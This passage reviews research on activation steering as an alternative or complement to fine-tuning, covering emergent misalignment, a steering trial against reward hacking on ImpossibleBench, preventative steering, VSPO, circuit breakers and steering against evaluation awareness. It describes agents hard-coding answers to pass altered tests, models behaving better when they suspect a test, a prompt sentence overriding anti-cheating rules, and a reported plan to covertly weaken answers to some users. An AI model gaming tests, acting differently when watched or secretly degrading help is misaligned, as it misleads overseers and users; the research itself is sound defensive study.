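Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Herbster and colleagues produced it by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. The model's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

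Steering the damaged model with the original model's honesty vector then raised its MASK score to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering, well above the score before fine-tuning. The original, fine-tuned and steered models all took the same test, but the results don't fairly compare the two methods, because the training data was meant to do harm and the vector to repair it. The repair was also incomplete, as 24.2% of answers were still misaligned with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering.

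Earlier work that Herbster and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets leads to similar directions of misalignment, and that a single direction can cause or remove misalignment. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of its side effects much as steering does, by pushing the model along a direction that many behaviours share.

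## Trials of steering in place of fine-tuning and alongside it

If fine-tuning works partly by shifting a model's activations in a few directions, a developer might skip the training and add those shifts directly. A developer could also steer the model during training so that the finished model behaves well without steering.

### Steering instead of training

The case for replacing fine-tuning with steering is mostly practical. A steering vector doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it off, change its strength from one request to the next, or use different vectors for different customers of the same model. A vector computed by averaging also needs no gradient training. Ostermann and colleagues recommend steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context, and fine-tuning for changes that should last and apply everywhere.

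One argument against steering is that it requires reading and editing activations, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. Steering also requires knowing which behaviour to change, whereas broad training on good responses can improve behaviours that nobody listed. Each new model needs its own vector, layer and strength, and even a single model may need different strengths for different tasks. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate additive steering almost entirely on single-turn chat, while developers increasingly run these models as agents that use tools.

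### Eight criteria for comparing the methods

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria, including specificity (changing only the intended behaviour) and composability (combining several adaptations without interference). A plus marks a strength that studies commonly find, a minus marks a drawback that they consistently report, and a zero marks mixed, thin or task-dependent evidence.

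| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged vectors | Trained edits (ReFT) | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | + | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Specificity | − | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | 0 | + |
| Data efficiency | − | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Composability | − | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Usability | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + | + |

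On these ratings, averaged vectors do better than LoRA on three criteria and worse on two, which is a weak case for replacing LoRA. Several of steering's favorable ratings are also based on little evidence.

Ostermann and colleagues base their reliability score for averaged vectors on the original papers and on the argument that averaging over many pairs reduces variance. Averaging does make the vector more stable, but Tan and colleagues showed that the vector's effect can still reverse from one question to the next, so a score of zero would fit better.

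Ostermann and colleagues give steering a plus for specificity based on MMLU scores, which can stay flat while a model's refusals change a great deal. Their plus for data efficiency reflects how few examples are needed to compute a vector, but with ten example responses per task, fixed steering did slightly worse than LoRA. They also describe steering against sycophancy as comparable to fine-tuning, but in the CAA experiment they cite, the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic had failed to learn the behaviour.

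Trained edits get a plus for reliability because of the results in the original ReFT paper. In later tests, LoReFT lowered mathematics scores on five models and nearly failed on a 27-billion-parameter one, which suggests a zero here too.

The zero for composability seems right. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared several ways of combining vectors and found that, with all of them, traits became weaker and text less coherent as the number of vectors grew.

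Reversibility gives steering little advantage over the alternatives, since a developer can also remove an unmerged LoRA. Full fine-tuning can be undone too, by reloading the original weights if the developer kept them, although Ostermann and colleagues mark it down on the grounds that undoing it requires retraining from the base model.

### A trial against reward hacking

Meek and colleagues tested steering on Qwen3.5-27B, working as a coding agent. They used 30 problems from ImpossibleBench, which alters the unit tests so that a program can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. An honest agent submits a proper solution and accepts the failed tests. They also ran the model on the original problems to check whether it could still program.

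They built vectors from three sources:

- **Averaged:** the difference between reasoning in which the model hacks and reasoning in which it declines to.
- **Trained:** gradient descent made 108 hacking sentences less likely and alternatives such as "I should not cheat here" more likely.
- **Rules:** the difference between reasoning that refers to a written set of rules against reward hacking and the rest of the model's reasoning.

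They then edited every reasoning token at layer 35. If p is the activation's projection onto the vector's direction, the new projection is

- p + s for addition,
- min(p, τ) for a cap,
- max(p, τ) for a floor.

In the two-dimensional example, a cap of 1 on the trait moves A from (3, 2) to (1, 2) and leaves B at (0, 2). Adding −2 to the trait also moves A to (1, 2), but it moves B to (−2, 2) as well.

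The table shows percentages of 60 runs for some of the settings. In the remaining runs on the impossible problems, the model neither hacked nor submitted an honest solution.

| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Averaged vector, addition (−4) | 2 | 88 | 70 |
| Averaged vector, cap (−16) | 0 | 85 | 73 |
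| Trained vector, addition (16) | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Trained vector, cap (−8) | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Rules vector, addition (8) | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Rules vector, floor (16.5) | 10 | 58 | 73 |

Steering clearly reduced hacking, and most settings did little measurable harm to programming. The apparent improvement from 75% to 82% is a difference of only four runs, and it disappeared when steering was slightly stronger. Meek and colleagues reported 20 steered settings on the same test problems, so the best setting would probably do less well on new problems.

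Plain addition did at least as well as capping here, although capping is appealing because it leaves most tokens alone. The averaged vector may do more than discourage cheating. The model tends to decline a hack just before finishing, and Meek and colleagues note that steering away from hacking also pushes the model towards submitting its work.

The main argument against steering is that prompting already works well. With the rules in its prompt, the model hacked in one run out of 60, which left almost nothing for a steering vector to improve. Meek and colleagues reply that prompts are fragile. When they added a sentence to the user's message saying that any rule standing in the way of passing the tests did not apply, the prompt lost most of its benefit. They did not report the same attack on a steered model, so the result does not show that steering is more robust.

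The vectors were partly effective on 309 tasks in ordinary language. The averaged vector reduced hacking from 42% to 28% when applied at three or more times the strength used for programming. A trained vector reduced hacking to 6%, but only after Meek and colleagues wrote new target sentences, and degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%.

The trial supports steering as a way to reduce a known fault in a finished model. It had no fine-tuning baseline, so it can't show whether training on the same transcripts would have worked better.

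### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering reverses the usual use of a vector. The developer adds the vector that promotes an unwanted trait while fine-tuning on data that contains the trait, then removes the vector before anyone uses the model. The method comes from work on persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for character traits.

A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Let t be the level of the trait that the weights produce, t* the level in the training responses, and ε the amount the vector adds. Suppose the loss is

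½(t + ε − t*)².

Training then moves t towards t* − ε. If t* is 3, ordinary training raises the trait from 0 to 3. With ε = 2 it rises only to 1, and with ε = 3 it stays at 0. A model that starts with the trait at 3 would fall to 1 with ε = 2.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, observed both effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on "evil" responses, such as advice to manipulate people, and had a judge model score the trait from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with preventative steering. On milder data, steering cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3. When they further trained a model that was already strongly evil, its score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without it.

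Gradient measurements showed that training without the vector pushed activations further along the trait direction, and that adding the vector reversed this push in all the traits and models tested. Removing this part of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversal can't be the whole explanation.

Preventative steering also blocked some harmless learning. When the evil responses were also in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary training and 50.8% after training with preventative steering. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but blocked the capitals too.

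Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through text, by asking for the unwanted trait during training and dropping the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents it as the simpler method because it only changes prompts. Grant and colleagues found that steering and inoculation prompting gave similar protection at settings with a similar effect on the capitals, but steering was much better at reducing a trait the model already had. In a mildly evil model, steering lowered the score by 28.2 points relative to unprotected training, compared with 4.8 for single prompts.

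Inoculation can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one asking for honesty.

### Later tests of preventative steering

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi, who also worked on persona vectors, applied the method to hallucination caused by fine-tuning on new facts. Teaching a model facts it doesn't know can also teach it to state things it is unsure of. Training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 new facts raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but made it hallucinate more.

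Both preventative and ordinary steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. At that level, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with ordinary steering. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU accuracy. Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor, although the share of new facts the model got wrong tripled, from 7% to 21%.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. After fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, the models complied with 61–91% of harmful requests from the HarmBench test. Preventative steering against hallucination reduced this to 4–22%, while MMLU scores barely changed. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher, even though the steering was meant to prevent it.

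Much of that improvement may simply have undone damage from the fine-tuning data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise.

Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination far less than Chen and Arditi did. Tang's group added the vector at one layer instead of at every layer, and their training data was full of hallucinations. Either difference could explain the gap.

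The direction of steering matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that steering away from a misaligned persona during training on bad medical advice made the misalignment spread more. The simplified calculation predicts this, because with ε = −1 the trait would end at 4 instead of 3.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Inoculation Adapters*. In each of nine setups, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. Of four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs. Inoculation prompting did badly in three setups where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, but preventative steering worked in two of them.

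Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the steering vector with a LoRA, which they train to show the unwanted trait, freeze during the main training and then discard. Its variants did better on average and worked in all three difficult setups, though the confidence intervals were wide. The benefit seems to come from supplying the trait during training, which either a steering vector or a LoRA can do.

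### Steering the samples in reinforcement learning

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the model almost never shows the desired behaviour, the responses in a group usually all get the same score, so training changes the model little.

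Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use steering to create the missing variety. Their method, vector-steered policy optimisation, writes each response in a group at a different steering strength β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is

r = r₀ + αβ,

where r₀ scores correctness and α sets the weight of the behaviour. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the responses that scored well, so nobody has to steer the finished model.

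If all five responses are correct, with r₀ = 1 and α = 1, their rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, and training favours the last two. Without the steering term, all five would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues built each vector from 200 pairs of responses that a stronger model had rewritten in opposite styles. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One set of models learned to explain answers as an expert would, and another in elementary terms. A higher level means a more expert style.

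| Method | Expert: level | Expert: accuracy | Elementary: level | Elementary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0 | 26.3 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 | 63.5 | 25.8 | 60.1 |
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 64.9 |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4 | 12.4 | 73.7 |

VSPO changed the style most and was also the most accurate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its lead in style was much smaller, at 46.1 against 43.1 for SFT in the expert setting and 19.9 against 20.1 for the best alternative in the elementary setting. In a test where the user's message suggested a wrong answer, VSPO raised accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%.

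The reward's weakness is that it depends on the steering strength applied and not on the behaviour in the text. If the expert vector also makes answers longer, VSPO will train the model to write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good vector. Their baselines leave out the simplest alternative, which is to apply the vector at inference instead of training with it.

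VSPO can provably need fewer training steps than GRPO if steering shifts enough probability towards the best response. The proof compares upper limits on the number of steps in a simplified one-step problem, so it doesn't guarantee faster training in practice.

### Training weights to produce chosen activations

A developer can also set a target for the activations and train the weights to reach it. Zou and colleagues did this in their 2023 work on representation engineering with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). In its basic form, LoRRA trains a LoRA to minimise

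‖h′ − (h + αv)‖,

where h is the original model's activation, h′ is the new one and v is a steering vector. The trained model then produces the steered activations by itself. Meek and colleagues class LoRRA with ReFT, since in both cases the learned change depends on the current activation.

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, need no vector. On harmful text, training reduces the cosine similarity between h′ and h until it reaches zero. On harmless text, it keeps h′ close to h. This is meant to remove the internal state from which the model would continue a harmful answer, without specifying a replacement. Both methods' training objectives are based on activations, so a developer still has to test whether the model's responses have changed.

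### What Anthropic has said about using steering

Anthropic has used steering to test models before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that researchers steered with contrast pairs and with sparse autoencoder features, and that the model's outputs then mentioned less often that it might be in a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that one misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% under such steering.

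A higher score could mean that steering revealed hidden misbehaviour, or that it caused some. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose real behaviour they knew. They had trained it to add type hints to its Python code more often in tests than in deployment. Steering it with a vector built from the model before this training made it behave in tests as it did in deployment. This is good evidence that the technique can work, though a habit of adding type hints is much simpler than a tendency to deceive.

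There is much less evidence of steering as a safeguard in a product. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system card for Claude Fable 5 about requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on these requests without telling the user, through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

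After an outcry over the secrecy, Anthropic apologised and, as Willison reports, began sending these requests visibly to an older model. The revised section of its system card describes classifiers that detect the requests and does not mention steering. The episode shows that a leading company considered steering for a product, but not how well the steering worked or whether it affected any user's request. It also shows that users can't see steering, which is a drawback in a safeguard.

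### Does steering help a well-trained, well-prompted model?

The sceptical view is that a developer who can describe or score the desired behaviour should train for it instead of steering. The reward-hacking trial fits this view, since a written set of rules produced nearly all of the effect. The mixed results from adding CAA to fine-tuned models also fit it.

Steering may also be less effective on stronger models. When steering takes Llama 3.3 70B's answer off topic, the model sometimes corrects itself and returns to the question. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites this recovery as a reason not to rely on steering in safety plans, but also calls for better experiments on larger models.

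The case for steering is stronger where prompts or training examples fall short. The RePS experiments showed that a user can't override a steering vector through conversation as easily as a system prompt. A model that suspects it is being tested can also doubt a prompt telling it the test is real, whereas a vector can act on the suspicion directly. In training, preventative steering worked on some traits that a prompt couldn't bring out, and VSPO produced behaviour that the model rarely showed on its own.

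Most of these trials use steering to improve training or testing, not to replace fine-tuning. None of them ran a direct test, which would start with a model after well-tuned supervised and reinforcement learning, give it the best available prompt, and measure whether a vector still improved behaviour on difficult cases.
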